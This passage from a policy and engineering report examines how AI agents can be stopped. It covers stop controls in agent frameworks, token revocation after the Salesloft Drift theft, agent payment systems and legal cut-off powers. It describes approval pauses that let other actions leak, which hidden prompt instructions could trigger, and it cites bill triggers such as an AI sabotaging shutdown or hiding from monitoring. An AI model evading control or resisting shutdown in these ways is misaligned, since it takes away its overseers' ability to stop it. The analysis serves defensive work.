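If a service offers no way to list its pending work, install a fence or prove that a job has ended or expired, nobody outside it can reliably tell whether the danger is over, and better engineering on the operator's side can't fix that. Both test cases with missing evidence ended as Indeterminate. A mill that takes orders by email would also end as Indeterminate, and the bakery owner would have to phone and ask. The protocol doesn't cover services that nobody has registered, so it would have missed the strangers' logins in the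 Hugging Face incident.

### Stop buttons in agent software

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the mill could try to stop the agent itself. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and can pause, cancel or time out a task. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan wrote tiny workflows that needed no AI model and recorded when each action took effect. None of the six frameworks fully guaranteed that nothing more would happen after a stop.

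| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan observed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Nothing sensitive happens until the person decides | Another action in the same step went ahead in all five frameworks that offer approval in advance |
| Resuming after a pause | Finished actions don't happen again | One design, in both of its programming languages, repeated actions that came before the pause |
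| Cancelling | Work in progress stops | Some tools finished their work after the cancellation |
| Timing out | Nothing happens after the deadline | Some actions took effect late, though one framework refused to set a timeout on a tool that it couldn't cancel |

The first and most surprising failure is that pausing an agent for approval may not stop its other actions. Suppose the bakery's agent decides to pay a new supplier and, in the same step, to email it the bakery's bank details. The payment waits for the owner's approval. If the framework pauses only the branch with the payment, the email goes out while she is reading the request, and rejecting the payment comes too late to stop it. According to LangGraph's documentation, the control can "pause graph execution", which most readers would take to mean the whole workflow.

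How often this happens depends on whether the AI model plans such actions side by side. In Khan's test with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs (18 per cent) leaked an action, and a leak followed every time the model produced such a plan. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. An attacker could trigger it by hiding suitable instructions in something the agent reads.

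Khan's remedy is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause, rejects them after a cancellation and blocks duplicates, which adds about a millisecond to each change. Khan tested the program himself, and it stopped every violation he had measured, but only on the condition that no action can bypass it. It also needs an operator who wants the agent to stop, so a fraud gang would not install it.

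Vendors' claims about "kill switches" should be tested too. Even if CrowdStrike's tool for terminating agents works as the company says, it can't recall an order that a supplier has already accepted, and it may not reach a sub-agent on somebody else's server. A buyer could ask the vendor for a demonstration in which an agent schedules an order for the next day, starts a sub-agent on another server and begins a slow file transfer. Someone then presses the switch, and the buyer records what still takes effect over the next two days. Without such a test, a buyer who sees an agent listed as "terminated" knows only that one process has ended.

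### The Drift thefts of August 2025

The mass revocation of Salesloft Drift tokens shows how the residual window compares with the other delays. Salesloft, a sales-software company, offered an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers connected to their Salesforce records through OAuth tokens. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

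| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The thefts from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 9 August | The attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | The last day of theft that Google's investigators observed |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the Drift tokens |
| 28 August | Google reports the email thefts and says it has revoked those tokens |

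*Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025), a post by the security company Field Effect, gives the date Salesloft confirmed the breach. The dates of the thefts and the mass revocation come from an alert by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, and the email dates come from Google.

The cut-off delay for Salesforce was therefore about 12 days, or 288 hours. Even if every stolen token had kept working for an hour after it was revoked, that hour would have been about 0.3% of the total. For the email accounts, 19 days passed between the known use of the tokens and Google's announcement. Both revocations came after the last theft investigators had seen, so they may have prevented further thefts but did not interrupt a known one.

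The companies got several things right. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* reports that Salesloft revoked both the access tokens and the refresh tokens. If it had revoked only the access tokens, anyone holding a refresh token could have requested new ones. Salesloft could revoke every token without working out which customers' tokens the attackers held, because all of them belonged to one named application. Innocent customers had to disconnect and reconnect Drift, a minor disruption compared with a frozen payroll account. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign*.

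The revocation did not disable the credentials that the attackers had already found. They had searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, none of which Salesloft had issued or could cancel. ThaiCERT says that Google told organisations using the integration to assume that their data was compromised, check their logs and replace their credentials themselves. One theft thus led to as many as 700 separate revocations, each with its own delay. An agent that collects credentials as it goes would also make many separate revocations necessary.

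### Design rules

The evidence supports a few rules for anyone who issues credentials to agents or accepts them.

1. *Issue short-lived tokens, and never let a child's token outlive its parent's.* The support for this is arithmetic, and it holds even when no revocation signal gets through. It assumes that services check expiry times and that the issuer refuses renewals.
2. *Give every agent application its own credentials, and revoke refresh tokens along with access tokens.* Salesloft could cut off all of Drift in one step for this reason. That is a single case, with operators who wanted to help.
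3. *Push revocation signals, but don't depend on them.* The 112 calls that got through in each faulty round are good evidence that a signal can fail unnoticed. How often this happens outside a laboratory is unknown.
4. *Make the final check where the action takes effect.* Khan found failures in all six frameworks, and Zhu and Wang's late job went through whenever the service had no fence. Different methods point the same way here, although both remedies have been tried only by the people who designed them.
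5. *Keep a list of an agent's queued jobs, reservations and sub-agents, and treat a service that can't account for them as unfinished business.* The argument for this is strong on paper. The practical evidence is thin, because most companies that an agent deals with have never had to supply such an account.
6. *Limit what a credential can do before anyone revokes it.* The Drift tokens were available to thieves for 12 days. A cap on the number of records that each token could fetch would have worked from the first day, though it would also have interrupted some customers' large but legitimate exports.

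## Can an agent's power to pay be built to stop on command?

Payment companies now offer agents credentials with built-in limits, like the cap suggested for the Drift tokens, and a user can cancel some of these credentials without losing her own card. A payment is authorised when somebody with the power to approve it does so, and settled when the money moves, which may be seconds or days later. Cancelling the credential before authorisation prevents the payment, but after settlement only a refund can return the money.

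### A card number for one agent

Suppose a café owner in Chicago wants an agent to buy aprons for her staff. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, which the company announced in April 2025, the agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent. Glenbrook's *Mastercard Unveils Agent Pay* quotes the company as saying that the tokens build on the technology behind contactless payments by phone. The purchase would go roughly as follows, based on a guide by Eco, a stablecoin company:

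1. The owner enrols her card and sets a policy: at most $200, only at clothing shops, for two hours.
2. Mastercard issues a token tied to that policy.
3. The agent finds aprons for $180 and submits the token at the shop's checkout. Mastercard has designed the token's code to fit ordinary card fields, so the shop needs no new software.
4. Mastercard checks the purchase against the policy, and the bank approves or declines it.
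5. The shop ships the aprons and collects the money, often a day or more later.

Until the fourth step, the owner can end the agent's session from her bank's app, according to Eco, and the bank or Mastercard can refuse the token. Her own card and the tokens of any other agents she uses keep working. Once the bank has approved the payment, she has to ask the shop to cancel the order, which it can easily do before it ships the aprons. If she had bought something that arrives instantly, such as an hour on a rented computer, she would have only seconds to cancel. After settlement, she can ask for a refund or dispute the charge through her bank.

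Visa's agent programme probably has the same stopping points, because both card networks keep their existing settlement and dispute rules. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from Suit Up Desk, an unsigned online wiki.

### A payment inside a web request

If the agent also wants a supplier's price list that costs one cent, it might pay in stablecoins through x402. According to RaidGuild's *How x402 Works*, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the price, and then the recipient, amount, time window, balance and signature are checked. If they are all valid, the payment goes to the blockchain, the coins move, and the agent gets the list.

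Sellers usually leave checking and sending payments to a service called a facilitator. Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* documents these as two separate calls, so a seller or facilitator can check a payment and then not send it. One software kit on Hex, a site for sharing code, protects buyers by not sending the payment if the seller's server returns an error instead of the price list.

But the gap is very short. In a sample payment from the blockchain Avalanche, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds, which is long enough for a program to stop the payment but almost never for a person. According to Fireblocks, a company that stores crypto keys for businesses, each signature also covers a single transfer of a specific amount. There is no standing permission to revoke, so the only useful stop is to refuse the next signature. Coinbase or Fireblocks can do that if it holds the key, but if the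 agent holds the key, nobody else can.

The facilitator is a weak place to stop payments because, according to Cloudflare, it never holds the money and sellers can do without it. Refunds depend on the seller's goodwill. There is no bank to dispute the payment with, and IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a draft that proposes an extension, says the basic protocol doesn't define what happens to a payment before or after the exchange, including any reversal. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the seller's address, but is unlikely to do so over one cent.

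### Signed proof of what the user allowed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025, works with both cards and stablecoins. It adds mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase that the agent makes while the user is away. For the aprons, it would go like this:

1. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which describes what it may buy, and a payment mandate, which describes how it may pay.
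2. The owner approves them on a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the order for $180.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for this exact order.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the owner's limits. It releases a payment token only if they match.
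6. The shop makes the same comparison for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so it requires ordinary software to do the checks. It also requires shops and credential providers to refuse a payment if they don't recognise a limit, which is safer than ignoring the limit.

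The design is weaker if the owner wants to withdraw a mandate before it expires, for example because the agent is behaving strangely. The verification steps in AP2's *Agent Authorization* don't include checking whether the user has withdrawn a mandate. The agent's software should let her manage active mandates, but she may no longer trust that software, and AP2 doesn't cover managing them through other trusted screens. Her surest option is to have her bank block the card, which also stops her own purchases with it. If she doesn't, the mandate keeps working until it expires, like a self-contained token.

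Developers noticed this gap early. In *Standardize Mandate Verification Flow*, the contributor shivankgoel asked for a way to revoke mandates after signing and proposed that shops check each one with its issuer. BIAN, which is promoting an additional layer to fill the gap, criticised the first version of AP2 in its *Agent Governance Protocol* because stopping an agent meant removing it from a list at every payment processor. The second version of AP2 allows extra fields in a mandate, one of which could point to a list of revoked mandates, but it doesn't require such a field.

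| How the agent pays | Stop before authorisation | Stop between authorisation and settlement | After settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | User ends the session; bank or card network refuses | Shop cancels the order, within hours or days | Refund, or dispute through the bank |
| x402 | Whoever holds the key refuses to sign | Seller or facilitator doesn't send the payment, within about a minute | Refund if the seller agrees |
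| AP2 mandate | Credential provider or shop refuses | Depends on the card or coin used | The same, with signed mandates as evidence |

Governments cannot directly stop an agent's payments in any of these systems and would have to order one of the firms in the table to do it.

### Fifty agents with a $200 cap

Every stop in the table requires someone to notice a problem, except when a payment breaks a limit the user has already set. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of allowed payees and a range of dates. Its sample mandate allows the agent to spend up to $200 at a single shop and expires after an hour.

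Caps apply to individual agents, however, and an operator may run many. If one operator runs 50 agents with a daily cap of $200 each, they can spend

50 × $200 = $10,000 a day

without any of them breaking a limit. If all 50 run on the same model and read the same misleading web page, they could all go wrong on the same day. Unless their permissions expire, the loss grows by up to $10,000 for each day that nobody notices. With a one-week expiry the most they can lose is $70,000, and with a one-day expiry it is $10,000. A cap that resets at midnight is also looser than it looks, since the agents could spend $20,000 between 23:55 and 00:05. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this.

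A cap on the agents' combined spending would be much tighter. Suppose each agent normally spends $30 a day, with a standard deviation of $40. Together they average $1,500 a day. If their spending is independent, the standard deviation of the total is

$40 × √50 ≈ $283

A combined cap of $2,400 is more than three standard deviations above the average, so it would rarely interrupt normal work, yet it reduces the most that could be lost in a day by 76 per cent. The operator should also keep the $200 caps, because otherwise one faulty agent could use up the whole budget. The calculation fails if all the agents restock on the last day of the month, so the cap needs to be higher on such days.

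None of AP2's eight limits adds up spending across mandates. The budget limit counts only payments under one mandate, so 50 agents with one mandate each have 50 separate budgets. The operator's bank could apply a combined cap if all the agents draw on one account. A fraud gang wouldn't request such a cap, and if it spread the 50 agents evenly over ten banks, each bank would see only five of them.

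AP2's per-payment limit is in cents, so the sample mandate writes $200 as 20000, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would apply a cap 100 times the intended one.

A list of allowed payees is the best limit for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that can pay only one mill and two hauliers can overpay them, but it can't pay anyone else. Putting a general marketplace on the list weakens the limit, because the agent can buy almost anything there.

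Whether an agent's crypto payments can be stopped depends on the wallet. Nobody can cancel a private key that controls a wallet directly. But some wallets are smart contracts that let their owner register a separate key for the agent, with a spending limit and an expiry date, and later cancel that key without moving the money. Payments the agent makes with that key fail once the blockchain has recorded the cancellation. This lets a cooperative operator quickly cut off an agent, but it doesn't help if a hostile operator or the agent itself controls the main key.

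### What companies have built and officials have asked for

Coinbase took a simpler approach with its Agentic Wallets. It keeps the private keys itself and never shows them to the AI model, according to Financial IT's *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents*. It also limits spending per session and per payment and blocks transactions it considers high-risk.

In June 2026 Coinbase launched a separate product, Coinbase for Agents, which it says lets a customer's own agent trade and pay "within limits you control". The agent can work from an isolated account or draw on the customer's main balance, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site. The isolated account is much safer, because its balance caps the loss even if every other control fails. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* reports that Coinbase designed the limits partly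 in case a customer's AI "goes rogue". Finer controls, such as a maximum trade size, were not yet available at launch. Coinbase announced new controls in November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), so customers had been letting agents trade with fewer controls for about five months.

Mastercard had planned to open Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent, an open standard for a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised (according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Infrastructure Problem Behind AI Shopping*). Google has handed further work on the AP2 specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. The alliance could make a revocation check compulsory in a later version.

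Officials have yet to answer many of their own questions about payments by AI agents. At a hearing of the US House Financial Services Committee on 2 September 2026, lawmakers pressed Circle on how smart contracts settle payments and which identity controls apply when software starts a transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

British rules already require payment companies to authenticate the payer with two independent elements, such as a password and a fingerprint, and to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses how an agent could satisfy these rules. One possibility is an exemption that lets customers list trusted merchants, whom they can then pay without authenticating again. Unlike AP2's list of allowed payees, this list doesn't block payments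 to other merchants. Because it removes a check on payments to trusted merchants, an agent could overpay them more easily, so the exemption needs a cap alongside it.

The journal finds no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant. It also suggests that firms may need technical and contractual means to suspend an agent immediately, though this is a lawyer's expectation rather than a legal requirement.

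### Would a harmful agent use a payment token?

Supporters of these systems argue that they make stopping an agent easy and precise. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), agents "may not need money; they need permission to spend it". A company can keep its money in one place and withdraw one agent's permission without affecting anything else. Each card token also carries an identifier for the agent, so a bank can tell which agent paid without the long search that shared keys require. If the café owner's agent misbehaves, her bank can stop it in seconds without preventing her from buying milk.

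Critics say only well-behaved agents will use these systems. A fraud gang won't give its agent a token with a $200 limit, and an agent that pays through x402 needs only a crypto wallet, with no account that anyone could close. The limits also apply to spending, while the gang's agent mainly collects money from victims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face paid nobody, so no payment token would have stopped them.

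Shops could make the tokens compulsory, and Mastercard encourages them to check agents' signatures before the agents reach the site, admit those Mastercard has approved and block untrusted traffic. But a shop can't block an agent it mistakes for a person. AP2 also has to work with shops that have not adopted it. When a shop reports that it doesn't accept mandates, the buyer may fall back on an ordinary checkout, where a harmful agent could enter a card number.

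Both sides can be right about different agents. The tokens are well suited to stopping a faulty agent whose operator cooperates, which may be the most common problem. They do little against an agent whose operator is hostile, unless banks and shops refuse to deal with agents that don't use them.

Measuring the share of harmful agents' spending that goes through stoppable payment systems would help to show how much those systems can achieve. The share for all agents would not, because it could be much higher. Suppose agents spend $100 million a month, $95 million of it through stoppable systems such as payment tokens and capped wallets. The share for all agents is 95 per cent. But if harmful agents account for $1 million of the total and spend only $100,000 of that through these systems, their share is 10 per cent.

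Card networks can count the payments made with their tokens, but nobody can count the payments of agents that pass as people. Investigators could start from confirmed cases of harm and record how the agent paid, whether anyone could have stopped the payment, and who would have had to act. If agents had used a stoppable system in only 10 of 200 cases, the true share would probably lie between about 3 and 9 per cent, and the critics would be right that few harmful agents use such systems. Investigators should record the amounts, not just the number of cases, because one unstoppable payment for a server could matter more than a hundred blocked small retail orders.

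## Who may order a cut-off, and on what proof?

A bank or model provider that can cut off an agent still needs legal grounds to do it. Some parties can act on a suspicion within minutes, while others need a judge's approval. The fastest powers tend to require the least proof and give the person affected the least chance to object.

### Four kinds of power

Companies such as model providers, mail services and exchanges rely on their contracts with customers, which usually let them suspend an account they believe is breaking the rules or endangering the service. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends an account over illegal or forbidden content must give its reasons, and most online platforms must let the user complain free of charge for six months. Elsewhere the customer may have to sue for breach of contract, as the firm that collected WikiLeaks' donations did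 in Iceland. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide to stop an agent that comes inside business software.

Banks can also hold a payment when they suspect a crime. A British bank that suspects an account holds criminal money risks committing an offence if it moves that money. English courts treat suspicion as a belief that there is a more than fanciful possibility of crime. The bank can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to make the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for up to 31 more days, which a court can extend. The bank generally may not tell the customer about its report. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed that such delays to payments in 2006 and 2007 had cost him over $300 million, but he lost the case in 2012.

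Courts require more proof. American courts have issued orders that let companies seize domains, and British police can ask a magistrates' court to freeze a bank account. The police must show reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from crime or is intended for use in crime. The second ground could cover a harmful agent's working funds.

Under US emergency economic powers, the president first declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury can then block the property of people who meet the criteria in a presidential order, even while it is still investigating them.

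| Who acts | Time to act | Proof required | Warning | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company under its terms | Minutes | Its own belief that the customer broke the terms | Often none | Complaint to the company, or a contract suit |
| British bank that suspects crime | Minutes | A more than fanciful possibility | None | No direct appeal, but the customer can sue the bank |
| British court that freezes an account | Hours to days after the application | Reasonable grounds to suspect | None if a warning would defeat the purpose | Request to the court to change or lift the order |
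| US government that imposes sanctions | Hours after its decision | Reason to believe that the person meets the criteria, or an open investigation | None | Petition to the Treasury, or a federal lawsuit |

Canada's 2022 order combined the reach of the last row with a standard of proof close to that of the first.

### Eighteen days without two models

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department gave the company 90 minutes and cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

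Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days, until public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The order was meant to stop cyberattacks, but the Washington think tank CEPA points out that it also took the models away from people who defend against such attacks.

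The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. The most likely basis, according to the law and policy website Just Security, is a 2018 export-control statute that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Congress exempted most decisions under that statute from the usual review by courts. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that using a model on Anthropic's own servers counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he mainly objects that no coherent framework governs when the government may use this power or by what standard. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the decision had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global.

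This is strong evidence that a government can shut down a hosted model within hours when the company obeys. Whether the shutdown prevented any attacks is unknown.

### Why an agent fits these powers badly

Sanctions lists and lawsuits name legal persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so an authority has to find a person or company behind it. Courts can hold that person or company responsible, as a Canadian tribunal did in 2024 when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. This would work against the bakery but not against the trading agent's company, which has been dissolved.

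Making agents legal persons would fill this gap only partly. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. The Commission never proposed it. A government could list an agent that was a legal person and freeze accounts in its name, but if the agent copied itself, the copy might need its own entry. An operator could also leave its agent with the debts and no money to pay them. The law can already act directly against some things without treating them as persons. Courts have long arrested ships whose owners are abroad, and governments can bring civil forfeiture cases against abandoned servers. In both cases the thing must be within the court's territory.

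Freezing an agent's money raises a separate problem, because the money often belongs to someone not suspected of a crime. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. A payment by a malfunctioning agent may not meet that test. American sanctions also have gaps, because they depend on a declared emergency over a largely foreign threat, and the Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling held that code nobody can control isn't property that sanctions can block.

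One incident can also involve several countries. Suppose the fraud gang rents a server in Germany, uses an American model, keeps its money in Britain and steals from people in Spain. A British freeze would block the account but leave the server running. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, run 24-hour contact points, but these mainly help investigators preserve and collect evidence. They don't give one country's police the power to suspend an account in another.

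### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers want kill switches, but Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. The most detailed answer is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The draft that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, covers an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

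Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The department's secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

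- A system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by a system killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- A system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.
- A system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft sets no standard of proof for that determination. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft gives users neither right, so if the department had the bakery's account suspended by mistake, the bakery would depend on the developer to object. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

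The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the government no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. An order could cut off a customer's access to the model, including the customer's API key, but not their card, mailbox or bank account. It also couldn't stop a copy of a model that someone had already downloaded.

The bill is hard to apply to a hostile operator. The fraud gang intends what its agent does, but the model's developer doesn't, and the draft doesn't say whether one party's lack of intention is enough for the bill to apply. The bill is also hard to apply to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents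 left the test when they reached the internet, but the bill's requirement that the company offer the system to others would still be an obstacle.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let developers control the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul feared that such a broad requirement would affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

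WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations can find, track and control agents. Those guidelines could speed up attribution, but they wouldn't give anyone new power to stop an agent.

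| Measure | Who decides on a cut-off | What the cut-off reaches | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | The developer's model and its users' access | In a House committee, 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's model | Fast passage blocked, 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A company's AI development | Introduced in July, with revisions proposed in November |
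| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Nothing directly | Announced on 9 September |
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the European Commission | AI systems and models on the EU market | In force |

None of these measures lets an official order a bank or mail provider to cut off an agent. The closest American law is the GENIUS Act, which will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins.

Lieu wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and he will join the House leadership. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has preferred that the industry police itself, and the accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond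 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

### Europe's power over systems

The EU's AI Act covers both AI systems and the models inside them, and an agent will normally count as a system. If a national authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the Act, it can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its country. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an order, but the authority can skip this step in urgent cases. The European Commission can separately ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

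These rules treat AI as a product, so they suit an agent that a company sells to thousands of customers and that keeps making the same mistake. They are too slow to stop a single agent that is emptying an account. Britain has no equivalent law for AI. A British account freezing order would cover the money whether a person or an agent was spending it, but police would have to connect the money with a crime.

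### Ending an agent's legal authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials to a legal document that someone can revoke. A register would record each agent as a legal object attached to an identified person or company. Contracts with clauses that software can check would set out what the agent may do. The agent's credentials would derive from those contracts, and each sub-agent's credential would derive from its parent's and couldn't exceed it. Before dealing with the agent, the mill's software would check that the agent's authority is valid and covers the order.

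If the bakery owner ends the agent's authority, every credential derived from that authority becomes invalid, including those of the agent's sub-agents. The system sends the revocation to the businesses the agent deals with. A business that doesn't receive it can still accept the agent's credential until the credential expires.

Under common law, a person who has presented someone as her agent can remain bound by what the agent does after she dismisses it, if the other party acts in good faith and hasn't heard of the dismissal. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court made a man pay for goods his wife bought after his insanity ended her authority, because he had presented her to the trader as his agent. By the same reasoning, the bakery might have to pay for flour its agent ordered after the bakery revoked the agent's token. Blycha and colleagues propose a contract term under which a recorded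 revocation counts as notice to the mill. Whether it also counts as notice to businesses outside the contract would depend on new legislation.

The design works best when the operator cooperates, but the contracts may still delay a revocation by requiring a notice period or time to remedy a breach. If the bakery and the mill had agreed on 24 hours, an agent placing a £60 order every five minutes could place 288 more orders, worth £17,280. The parties can avoid this by letting the owner's own instruction take effect at once, or by narrowing the agent's permissions during the notice period.

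A fraud gang has no reason to register its agent, and revocation has no effect on an agent that was never in the system. Blycha and colleagues rely on businesses to refuse unregistered agents, which fails if the agent passes as a person. If the gang does register, perhaps under a borrowed name, a ruling by a court or other binding body could end the agent's authority everywhere in the system at once, so the police would not need a separate order for each service.

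The uncontrolled case shows the design's most useful feature, which is that its triggers include a change in legal status and the expiry of a contract. If the trading agent had been registered, its company's dissolution could have ended its authority without anyone noticing the agent. But the agent could still trade wherever nobody checks the register. Blycha and colleagues also accept that their design can't stop someone from copying a downloadable model onto hardware outside the system. They haven't yet tested the architecture, and they list empirical validation among their open questions.

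### Acting first or getting an order first

Requiring an order first lengthens the decision part of the cut-off delay. In the invented card fraud, the agent takes £720 an hour and the delay is 220 minutes. If getting a judge's order takes another 12 hours, the delay rises to 940 minutes and the loss from £2,640 to £11,280. Acting without waiting for an order avoids that extra loss, but an innocent customer who is cut off stays cut off until someone reviews the decision.

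Let q be the chance that a suspected agent is harmful, h the harm it does per hour and W the hours needed to get an order. Let c be the cost per hour of cutting off an innocent customer, and V the hours until a review restores access. Acting first does less harm on average when

q × h × W > (1 − q) × c × V

This assumes that the judge would refuse every mistaken request and grant every correct one. If an innocent customer loses £30 an hour, acting first is better whenever q is above these levels:

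| Review after a cut-off takes | Order takes 12 hours | Order takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.7% | 8% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 20% |
| 7 days | 37% | 88% |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that used its full 48 hours to object could wait at most seven days for the secretary's answer. In the earlier screening example, only about 1 per cent of alarms were correct. With alarms that unreliable, acting before an order is issued makes sense only if the review takes about two hours and the order would take half a day.

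The answer also depends on what is cut off. Suspending a card token that only the agent uses may cost an innocent customer £1 an hour, so acting before getting an order is justified even on a weak suspicion. Freezing the payroll company's account could cost thousands of pounds an hour, which would justify waiting for an order unless the suspicion is strong or the harm very large. Costs rarely grow as steadily as the formula assumes. For example, a freeze that ends an hour before wages are due does much less damage than one that ends an hour after.

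Records of past suspensions could show, for each measure, whether it is better to act first or to get an order first. Acting first would be favoured if reviewers confirm most suspensions and correct the mistakes within hours. Evidence that most suspensions hit innocent customers, or that a judge on night duty can decide within an hour, would favour getting an order first. The quick Binance freeze supports acting first when stolen coins are moving, but the long wait for a court ruling on Canada's 2022 freezes supports getting an order first.
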